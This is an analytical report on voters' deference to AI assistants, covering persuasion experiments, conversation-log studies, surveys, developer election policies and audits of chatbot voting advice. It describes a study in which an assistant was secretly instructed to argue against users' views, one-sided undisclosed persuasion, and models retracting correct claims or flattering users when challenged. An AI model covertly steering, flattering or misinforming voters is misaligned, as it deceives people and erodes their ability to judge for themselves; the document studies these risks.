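People can judge some arguments without trusting the chatbot that makes them. If a chatbot points out that a voter's support for rent control conflicts with something else she just said, she can see the conflict for herself. It can also cite a fact she already knows. But the most persuasive conversations contained dozens of claims, and few people would check that many while chatting.

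Someone who takes facts on trust but draws her own conclusion is using her own judgement, and she can change her mind if she learns that a fact was false. Her position is different from Miss Allcard's and closer to that of the wife in *Etridge* who relies on her husband to describe a loan, and whose trust does no harm if he describes it fairly. Omissions can matter as much as errors, as with the correct but incomplete advice in *Inche Noriah*.

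Evidence that AI persuades through facts therefore weakens the comparison with undue influence less than it seems to. The main concern becomes whether those facts are accurate and balanced. If a model is instructed to argue for one side and 62% of its claims are accurate, it abuses the trust of anyone who assumes it is informing her impartially. An assistant that gives an accurate and balanced account does not abuse that trust, even if she believes everything it says. Most of these experiments used models instructed to persuade, so their results are weak evidence of how much ordinary answers to voters' questions persuade.

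### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary the kind of message as well as the label. Researchers could write four messages on the same policy: a recommendation without reasons, an argument from premises the reader already accepts, an argument from facts she can't check, and the same facts confirmed by a source she had earlier said she trusted. Each message would appear word for word under several labels, including a well-known assistant, a human expert, an anonymous stranger and a source with a visible record of mistakes.

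The explanations predict different results:

| Message | If only arguments matter | If standing makes facts believable | If standing replaces arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | Label makes no difference | Label makes little difference | Label matters |
| Argument from accepted premises | Label makes no difference | Label makes little difference | Label matters |
| Facts the reader can't check | Label makes no difference | Label matters | Label matters |
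| The same facts, confirmed | Label makes no difference | Label makes little difference | Label matters |

Only the last column describes the kind of deference that Miss Allcard showed. The most informative comparison is between the unconfirmed and the confirmed facts. If naming the assistant makes people more likely to be persuaded before the facts are confirmed but not afterwards, its standing had its effect by making the facts believable.

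Prewritten messages lack the back-and-forth that made conversation more persuasive, so the researchers would also need a live version in which the model isn't told which label the participant has seen. They should use contested political questions as well as factual mistakes, and ask participants again some weeks later.

The experiment would have to be large. Gallegos and colleagues planned for about 500 people per label to detect a difference of 3 points. Testing whether such a difference appears with unconfirmed facts and vanishes with confirmed ones means comparing two differences, which would take about 4,000 people even with two labels. That is still only about a twentieth of the number who took part in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

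## Deference to AI assistants in everyday use

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. Outside a study, people decide what to ask an assistant, and they seldom ask about politics. This gives the assistant few chances to change their political views, however much they respect its answers.

### An assistant that argued without being asked

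In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant to test persuasion in ordinary use. It offered web search, voice and file uploads, much as ChatGPT and Claude do, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota spent the first four weeks getting used to it by planning trips, checking political claims and looking up economic data. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

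The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for eight weeks. In one group, of 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was to raise the subject only where it fitted the conversation, at most once per conversation, and to make its case in a sentence or two. The other two groups used the assistant without that instruction. At the end, one of these groups, of 632 people, had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. All participants earned money for having at least ten conversations a week, on any subjects they liked.

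Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give the hidden arguments a good chance. Few Americans have firm views on it, and ordinary questions about jobs, money or automation offer openings to mention it. The effect was still about a tenth of that of the open conversation:

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
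| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, treated as a ballot proposal | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of the sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The effect of the hidden arguments was barely distinguishable from zero, with a margin of error from about 0 to 0.069 standard deviations. The one-point change on the imaginary ballot could easily be due to chance. Velez and colleagues compare the size of the hidden arguments' effect to that of campaign advertisements on how much people like a candidate.

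### Why the hidden arguments did so little

After five weeks, only a third of the group had held a conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had encountered the subject at least once.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Some mentions of basic income did not argue the intended side, and the hidden instruction raised the share of people who received such an argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the effect on the people whom the arguments reached:

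0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

If the participants who were not reached would have responded like those who were, reaching everyone would have doubled the effect, to only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark has little room for the facts that made chatbots persuasive in the laboratory. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for such remarks saw more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

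Timing exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The researchers measured attitudes immediately after the open conversation, but a participant might have read the last hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those reached by a hidden argument was 0.14, about two fifths of the open conversation's 0.36. This comparison is only suggestive, because participants chose what to discuss and when. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the 0.36 lasted.

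If people deferred to the assistant, those who trusted it should have changed their minds more. The effect was 0.060 among participants who had trusted it before the hidden arguments began and 0.021 among the rest. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance, so the experiment doesn't settle whether trust mattered.

### When the user asks for a recommendation

The experiment tested unprompted persuasion. Participants had not asked for the assistant's opinion on basic income, which it slipped into answers about something else. By contrast, a voter who asks which candidate to choose wants the assistant's advice.

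The Philadelphia Inquirer describes one such voter, a liberal Democrat named Taylor, who hoped to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from finishing in the top two in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. She asked Claude for strategic voting options, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a City Council member. Velez and colleagues did not test such advice, so the tiny effect they found doesn't show how often people like Taylor would follow it.

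Their pilot study comes closer. In July, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. With some participants, chosen at random, the assistant had instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health without revealing that it was taking a side. With the others, it gave a balanced account. Afterwards the two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and no longer detectable after nine weeks.

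One of the more durable changes was in a factual belief. For about two months, people who had received the one-sided account were less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. They had probably trusted the assistant's description of the research. But the researchers had chosen the subject, and none of the participants had asked for a recommendation.

Requests for voting recommendations appear to be rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or about 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation.

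*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Claude data from April and May by the newsletter Free Systems, also puts politics at about half a percent of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. In states that held primaries in May, politics' share of conversations rose by about a fifth.

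These figures depend on what counts as politics. In Anthropic's September data, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined. The figures also don't separate harmless explanations from influential ones. If a voter asks only what a ballot measure would do, an answer that leaves out the cost could still decide her vote.

### Users who put the AI above themselves

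In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", or signs that a conversation could distort a user's picture of reality, replace their value judgements or lead them to act in ways that don't fit their values. They also measured four conditions that might make these outcomes more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and authority projection, in which users treat the AI as a superior or definitive authority.

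A small Claude model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated authority projection in the rest:

| Level | How the user treats the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or a peer, with freedom to disagree | |
| Mild | As an authority now and then, on particular subjects | "you're the expert on this" |
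| Moderate | Regularly places its judgement above their own | "you know better than me" |
| Severe | As a sovereign or divine authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

This scale misses deference that users don't express in writing. Robert Siebelink, the Californian who filled in his ballot with Claude's help, could have copied every recommendation without typing a word about Claude's judgement, leaving the classifier little to detect. A high rating also doesn't mean that the user was unwise to defer. Sharma and colleagues point out that people commonly and appropriately treat medical professionals as authorities.

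Severe authority projection occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, was much more common, at about one in 300. The researchers sorted 539 conversations by the role the user had given the AI. The most common role was expert, mentor or adviser. In the next largest group, users had made the AI their servant, and the classifier had included these conversations by mistake. Other users called it "Master" or addressed it as a god, a parent or a husband, sometimes as part of a role-play. Only some of the 539 conversations therefore resemble a client's deference to a trusted adviser.

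Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with authority projection. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had actually come to hold false beliefs or act against their own values. Among conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, authority projection and attachment were most strongly linked to these signs.

Part of this link may come from the definitions. If a user begs Claude to decide for him because it knows better, that message counts towards both authority projection and handing over decisions. The same model also assigned both ratings from the same transcript. The study therefore can't show that seeing the AI as an authority caused anything.

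Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations with Claude, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. In some of the latter, users had sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it. The researchers knew nothing about what happened outside each conversation, and they consider both figures lower bounds because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to mention it.

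Little of this material is about civic life. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health. The rate was also about 5% for society and culture, the category closest to politics, but the study has no separate figure for elections. Users who asked for moral verdicts mostly wanted Claude to judge people in their own lives, although some asked about public figures.

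### Conversations that users rated highly

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they seemed to have acted against their own values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted doing so.

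People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Still, the result matters because developers have used human ratings to train models. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how often answers were disempowering.

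### How many people use chatbots for elections

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Around four in ten searched for information with them, but only 13% used them to get news. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results.

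Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, slightly below the one in five who reported consulting chatbots in the September survey. The share was 21% among voters under 35 and 8% among those over 65. It was 9% among voters who had not decided which party to support for Congress, lower than among partisans. But 62% of all voters expected to use Google Search, so many more may read AI answers about candidates without looking for them.

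Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March poll of 1,000 adults, found that 37% would be comfortable using a chatbot to help them decide which candidate to vote for in the midterms. Yet 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

Few Americans say they have much trust in chatbots on public affairs. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a survey of 1,036 adults in July and August, found that only 7% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in what chatbots tell them about the government, the lowest figure for any of 15 sources, including businesses and social media. Only 9% said they would be very or extremely likely to consider something factual if an AI had verified it, compared with 49% if scientists had. To check news about the midterms, 4% would turn first to a chatbot and 37% to an internet search.

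Trust in chatbots is low but has grown. In the same survey, 16% thought chatbots' answers were always or often based on facts, up from 8% in a 2024 poll reported by Fortune (2024). In the poll reported by Caucus AI, 14% of voters considered AI more accurate than the candidates on information about candidates, 36% considered the candidates more accurate, and another 36% considered neither accurate.

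But people use sources they don't highly trust. In the AP-NORC survey, 11% got information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day, while 7% trusted chatbots highly. Even if everyone with high trust was a daily user, more than a third of daily users did not trust chatbots highly. These groups contained only about 114 and 73 people, so the exact share is uncertain. The gap is much wider for social media, which 42% used daily for such information and 12% trusted highly.

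Averages for the whole population include the roughly half of adults who don't use chatbots. People who do use them can be much more positive. According to Pew Research Center (2026), nearly everyone who gets health information from chatbots finds it at least somewhat helpful. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports a study of 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, in which those who used a chatbot about the 2024 election rated its information trustworthy and unbiased. That chatbot was built as a nonpartisan guide, so a general assistant might not earn the same ratings.

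In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by Anthropic (2026), 56% named cognitive dependency on AI as a fear. People with this fear could check an assistant's answers more carefully, or they might follow the answers anyway.

### What the three kinds of evidence can show

A voter who says she distrusts AI might ask Claude about a school board race and then vote for the candidate its answer favours. A survey could record her distrust and her use of Claude, and a conversation log would contain her question and the answer but not her vote. To find out whether the answer changed her vote, researchers would have to randomly give similar voters different answers and compare their choices. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen calls such randomised trials the gold standard for measuring how AI affects people.

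The field experiment, the logs and the surveys all suggest that political deference is a small part of everyday AI use. Political subjects rarely came up on the researchers' platform or in Claude conversations. Few users openly placed Claude's judgement above their own, and few Americans say they highly trust chatbots on public affairs.

In surveys, 15% to 20% of voters report or expect consulting AI about elections, but only about 0.5% of Claude conversations in late September concerned elections. Much of this gap can arise because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of conversations. On the platform built by Velez and colleagues, 1,501 of 202,521 conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterms, or 0.7%. The average participant held 64 conversations in that time. If each of the 1,501 had come from a different person, nearly half of the participants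 would have had one. The true share was probably lower, since some people must have had more than one.

Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. Voters in these races may have no prior opinion and no other source to check the chatbot's answer against, so even a few conversations can have a disproportionate effect.

Gausen says that influence accumulates and can grow with repeated exposure. Velez and colleagues saw no clear growth in their weekly surveys, but their participants received few arguments. The assistant mentioned basic income in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when it argued for the policy and 1.8 when it argued against it. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about how influence grows for someone who discusses politics with the same assistant every day.

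The evidence also conflicts on whether users would punish a company for influencing them. In the field experiment, people who received the hidden arguments found the assistant slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they trusted it no less. Velez and colleagues infer that covert persuasion could drive customers away. But users in Sharma and colleagues' data gave higher ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or judgement.

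The direction of the influence may explain the difference. The hidden instruction made the assistant argue against what each participant already thought, whereas Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing with them. Customers may therefore leave an assistant that argues against their politics but reward one that makes them more certain of views they already hold.

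## What assistants tell voters and what their developers' rules say

Before the 2024 American election, OpenAI worked to stop ChatGPT from recommending candidates or expressing political preferences, even when users explicitly asked. By the time a user named Adam Johnson spent an evening comparing candidates with ChatGPT two years later, OpenAI had rewritten its rules, but ChatGPT still replied that it should not tell him how to vote.

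### The developers' rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that it publishes the document because it wants AI that many people can understand and help shape, not AI controlled by a few. An earlier revision, announced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, endorsed intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* applies this idea to politics. On subjects where viewpoints compete, ChatGPT should be objective by default and help users explore several perspectives instead of giving them a single answer.

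OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) repeats that commitment and adds that ChatGPT should not manipulate users, or hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them in one direction. The stated aim is for people to make their own decisions. OpenAI also bans political advertising on its platform and the mass production of messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. But unlike the company's statement about 2024, the page contains no explicit rule on recommending candidates, so it is unclear from the page what ChatGPT should do when a voter asks whether to vote for Shelley Moore Capito, for example.

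OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026, five days before the midterms. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the spec is organised around five values because models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Two of the values bear on voting advice. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines faithfulness to human intent as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it, and facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

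Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying that a model undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment" when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out something the user has overlooked, for example that she might regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has made. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT could tell a voter that her favourite candidate has no policy on the issue she called most important, and then leave the choice to her.

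Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. One difficult case is a voter who says "just tell me who to vote for." Her request is clear, but doing as she asks may not strengthen her ability to choose for herself.

Anthropic's approach depends more on character than on rules, as Mowshowitz also observes. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) said that Claude should give accurate, balanced answers that help users reach their own conclusions without steering them towards a viewpoint, and should treat different political views with equal depth, engagement and rigour. This principle comes from Claude's constitution, the January 2026 document that describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. During training, the company rewards answers that reflect those values, and it adds explicit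 instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai. It does this because it thinks AI models can be good for democracy if they answer voters accurately and impartially. The update has no explicit rule on naming a candidate either.

Developers' election plans also respond to concerns about deceptive AI-generated material. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) describes a letter that Senator Mark Warner sent to technology companies in March, recommending measures against such material in elections. Much of OpenAI's election page covers watermarks, cyber defence and misuse by outsiders. None of these measures addresses the risk that a voter will trust an assistant's honest answer too much.

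### Testing models against the rules

*SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models from six developers followed their developers' written rules. Anthropic's models did best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models tended to do better at presenting varied political opinions. These models are old and the rules have since changed, but the contrast matters because an answer can include several opinions and still push the reader towards one of them.

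Anthropic tests its models for even-handedness before each launch by giving them prompts that express views from across the political spectrum. A model scores poorly if, for instance, it defends one position at length but gives the opposing one a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. The test compares how a model treats opposing views, so a model with a high score could still tell a voter something false about a particular candidate.

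### Wrong and incomplete answers

In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described an independent study by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and xAI's Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure may overstate the problem, because an answer with correct facts and a poor source counts as a failure.

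*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026), published the day before the midterms, reported on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides. The leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. That figure is the highest rate in the review, not an average.

Some of the failures were omissions. States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI and found that they connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time (*States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*). The organisation recommends using AI alongside official information, not in place of it.

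Both developers have tried to fix this by connecting their assistants to better sources. By 20 October, ChatGPT was linking to official sources and using data on registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local officials. Claude shows a banner for TurboVote, a service from the same organisation, to users who ask about these topics. Anthropic also tested whether Claude searched the web when asked about the midterms, using more than 600 variations of its questions. Opus 4.7 did so 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. Searching can turn up current facts, but Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the answers were right. The Democracy Works data covers how to vote, so it would not correct a mistake about a senator's voting record.

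### Whether assistants name a candidate

In ordinary use, ChatGPT seems to follow OpenAI's old rule closely. When CITP had ChatGPT users ask their own accounts about the midterms, the judges found an outright endorsement in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Endorsements were rare whether memory was on or off, although memory changed the structure of the answers, including how they cited government websites.

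However, ChatGPT's underlying model can name a candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a study by Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, and told them to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides". GPT picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok picked the Republican in 92%. The two models agreed less than 10% of the time.

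Local politics made some difference. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts (85%), and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones (65%). Some of Grok's lean may come from the sources it finds online. Its search results included posts on X in 41% of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. The study doesn't show whether those sources changed Grok's choices.

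OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The CITP result supports this objection, since ordinary users almost never got an endorsement. But other companies build their own apps with that interface, and voters who use them may not get ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI also lets users override the default of objectivity, so a user who forbids hedging is arguably asking the model to abandon it.

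The forced choices are therefore weak evidence of how often assistants endorse candidates, but good evidence against deferring to an endorsement. Lange argues that users should not defer when a comparably reliable source disagrees, and here two leading models disagreed in more than nine out of ten races. If a voter followed her assistant's recommendations, her choice of app would in effect determine which party she voted for. Neither study answers the more important question of whether the same leanings affect which facts ChatGPT selects when it endorses nobody.

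Claude advised Taylor, the Los Angeles voter who wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, to vote for Karen Bass, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. It also described each race and linked to voter guides. Pratt lost, and both Bass and Nithya Raman advanced to the general election. Anthropic's principle of treating viewpoints equally does not clearly forbid this advice, because Taylor had supplied the viewpoint herself and asked how best to act on it. Whether Bass was the better tactical choice depended on a forecast of the vote, which Taylor could hardly check.

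Audits like these can also go out of date quickly. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes a study that put 12,000 questions to a dozen leading models almost daily during the 2024 campaign. The traits that the models associated with each candidate shifted over time, and the researchers found the models "sensitive to steering". *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* (Hsu) reports that another MIT team is studying the answers that different voters receive. The team says it is too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias, but one member, Adam Berinsky, warns voters against treating AI as a neutral source.

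### Gemini's advice to German voters

Germans choose among several parties rather than between two main candidates, as American voters usually do, so an adviser can correctly place a German voter on the left or right and still pick the wrong party. Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tested usually recommended a party when pressed. They say most developers practise "soft censorship", which discourages such answers without blocking them.

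In the main test, Gemini 3 Flash received the German voters' answers on the three issues in tables of 20 people each, with positions from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5. It had to fill in one party name per person, without comment. It did not see anyone's age, education or actual vote.

Atkinson and Saproza compared its choices with those of an "expert model". This takes the parties' positions from a 2024 survey of political scientists and picks the party with the highest congruence, meaning the smallest importance-weighted distance from the voter. Two differences then measure the quality of the advice:

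congruence gained = congruence of Gemini's choice − congruence of the party the person voted for

congruence missed = congruence of the best available party − congruence of Gemini's choice

Here is an invented voter who cares most about immigration, with three invented parties:

| | Taxes | Immigration | Climate | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter's position (importance) | 4 (2) | 9 (5) | 8 (3) | |
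| Party A | 7 | 7 | 8 | −(6 + 10 + 0) = −16 |
| Party B | 9 | 10 | 10 | −(10 + 5 + 6) = −21 |
| Party C | 4 | 5 | 4 | −(0 + 20 + 12) = −32 |

Suppose a voter chose Party C, but Gemini recommends Party B. Voting for Party B would have raised her congruence by 11 points, while voting for Party A would have raised it by 16.

Just over a third of the real respondents had already voted for the party that Gemini named. Across all respondents, the average gain was 7.84 points, which is like moving about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. The predicted gain was 43% higher for people least interested in politics than for those most interested, and 32% higher for people with the least formal education than for those with the most. These voters had more to gain because they were less likely to have chosen a well-matched party on their own.

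Gemini and the expert model chose the same party for just under 70% of respondents. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of respondents, while the expert model recommended it to about 19%, and about 15% had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2%, compared with the expert model's 5%. The other small party that Gemini rarely recommended, BSW, combines left-wing and right-wing positions.

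Most of the disagreements were between parties on the same side, left or right. The extra AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the expert model matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. These recommendations may still be serious errors, because for a conservative who would never vote for the far right, the difference between the CDU and the AfD can matter more than anything on the three scales. The expert model doesn't account for this either, since it uses only the same three issues. People also vote on a party's record in government, its leaders and many other policies, so a gain in congruence doesn't prove that someone voted wrongly.

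The tilt was not due to chance, since the parties' shares were almost identical when Atkinson and Saproza reran the whole test. Individual advice was less stable, and 15% of respondents got a different party recommendation from exactly the same information.

Atkinson and Saproza can only suggest causes. The AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data, or Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts. It may also apply a different theory of voting, under which people prefer a party that takes a strong stand on their side of an issue. Under that theory, the invented voter should choose Party B for its stricter line on immigration, although Party A is closer to her overall. Political scientists disagree about which theory is better, so some of Gemini's apparent mistakes could be defensible, but it doesn't tell voters which theory it used.

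### Voting advice applications

Germany already has a popular tool for this job, the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice application whose makers publish how it matches users with parties. Its calculation is similar to the expert model's. Atkinson and Saproza cite other research in which language models had trouble placing German parties where the parties' own Wahl-O-Mat answers put them.

When a tool's method is published, anyone can examine its makers' choices, such as which questions to ask and which formula to use. Those choices can still keep the tool from being neutral, and researchers have shown that the choice of formula affects which parties it recommends. But publication protects even users who would never do the arithmetic themselves, because a rival party or a journalist can do it and complain publicly. If Gemini's makers quietly changed how it weighed immigration, critics would have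 to run an experiment like Atkinson and Saproza's to find out, and might still not learn the reason.

Assistants have the clear advantage that they can reach voters who would never look for a voting advice application such as the Wahl-O-Mat. The people who use these applications most are young, highly educated and very interested in politics, so the tools mainly reach those who need them least. Other voters may already have Gemini or ChatGPT on their phones, and they can begin with the issues they care about instead of a fixed questionnaire. But because they aren't filling in a questionnaire, their questions won't look like the rows in Atkinson and Saproza's tables. They probably won't rate immigration as 9 out of 11, and their earlier conversations may affect the answers.

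Some researchers have tried to combine the two kinds of tool. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a nonpartisan AI guide that drew on Ballotpedia's data and was tested on voters in California and Texas in 2024. People who used the guide reported choosing candidates closer to their policy preferences than a comparison group did, whose members used whatever source they liked. The guide's users also reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party.

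Macdonald (2026) reports on three experiments in which Semra Sevi and colleagues invited nearly 2,900 politically unaffiliated voters under 35 to discuss their policy priorities with a voting advice chatbot. The researchers found large effects on knowledge. A guide like Stanford's can restrict its facts to a named database, which outsiders can check, but a language model still selects which of those facts to mention.

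### What happens when a user objects

A voter who doubts an assistant's answer can say so. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, from September 2026, examines what models do next. The researchers wrote 210 questions on seven subjects, including politics, that asked for a fact, an explanation or advice. After a model answered, they challenged its answer in one of six ways:

| Challenge | What the user disputes | Example |
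|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | Whether the claim is true | "That's completely false." |
| Evidence or source | The grounds for it | "That's baseless." |
| Competence | The model's knowledge or ability | "Your reasoning is flawed." |
| Established knowledge | Whether it fits what experts accept | "That contradicts standard interpretations." |
| Role | The model's right to advise | "You're not qualified to advise on this." |
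| Accountability | The harm the advice could do | "That advice could cause real harm." |

Each challenge came in mild, medium and strong versions, and the 14 models gave 32,340 replies in total. The researchers classified each reply by what happened to the original claim, whom the model treated as the authority, how it handled the disagreement socially, and what support it offered.

Models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. Yet 85% of replies validated the user with an apology, praise or agreement. A third contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those apologies came with an unchanged claim. For a voter, a polite reply is therefore weak evidence that the model has abandoned its original claim.

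When users challenged advice, models referred them to an outside authority in 28% of replies. The share was 57% for health and 49% for law, where a model can suggest a doctor or a lawyer. It was 6% for facts and 3% for explanations. Voters have no comparable professional to consult about which candidate to choose, although an election office can settle a question about deadlines.

GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Overall, though, the differences between models did not track their capability. Models from Chinese developers kept their claims more often than those from American developers (76% versus 58%).

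When a user disputes a registration deadline, a model should stand by it only if it is correct, so neither firmness nor flexibility is good in itself. The researchers make the same point, and present their categories as descriptions of behaviour, not grades. The finer distinctions are also uncertain, since two human experts agreed on what had happened to the claim in only 69% of a sample of replies. The models had no web search, so ChatGPT or Claude might respond differently in their own apps.

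The study cites earlier research in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when users only asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. If an assistant does this when asked about a candidate's record, a sceptical supporter may get it to retract an accurate but unwelcome fact, while a more trusting voter accepts its first answer.

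## Ways to reduce undue deference on contested civic questions

Suppose a city is about to vote on a proposal to cap yearly rent increases at 3% in buildings more than 15 years old, and a voter asks an AI assistant whether to support it. If the assistant retracts a correct fact because she objects, it loses some authority over her but leaves her worse informed. A good safeguard would let her keep relying on the assistant for what the measure says, make her more cautious about disputed forecasts, and leave her to choose between security for current tenants and vacancies for newcomers.

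Most tests of safeguards against undue deference use questions with right answers, often medical or logical ones, so they can't show whether a safeguard helps voters make up their own minds about a contested question such as rent control.

### Stating uncertainty in words or numbers

An assistant can say how sure it is, so that users know which answers to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Kim and colleagues that people relied less on a model's wrong answers when it began with "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal phrase, "there is an uncertainty, but...", worked less well. However, people may overlook hedges. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical chatbots, participants rated answers as confident even when the wording was tentative, as in "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration".

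Villavicencio and colleagues tested ways to show a language model's uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with the model's answers, half of which were wrong, along with links and a search tool. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the most uncertain words.

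The single score for the whole answer did not change how often people agreed with the model or how often they were right. Shading raised agreement from 67% to 73%, perhaps because the unshaded words seemed reliable. People who saw a score for each step opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and also searched the web less. None of the displays made people more accurate. The single score and the step scores lowered people's confidence in their own answers, but not in the model's.

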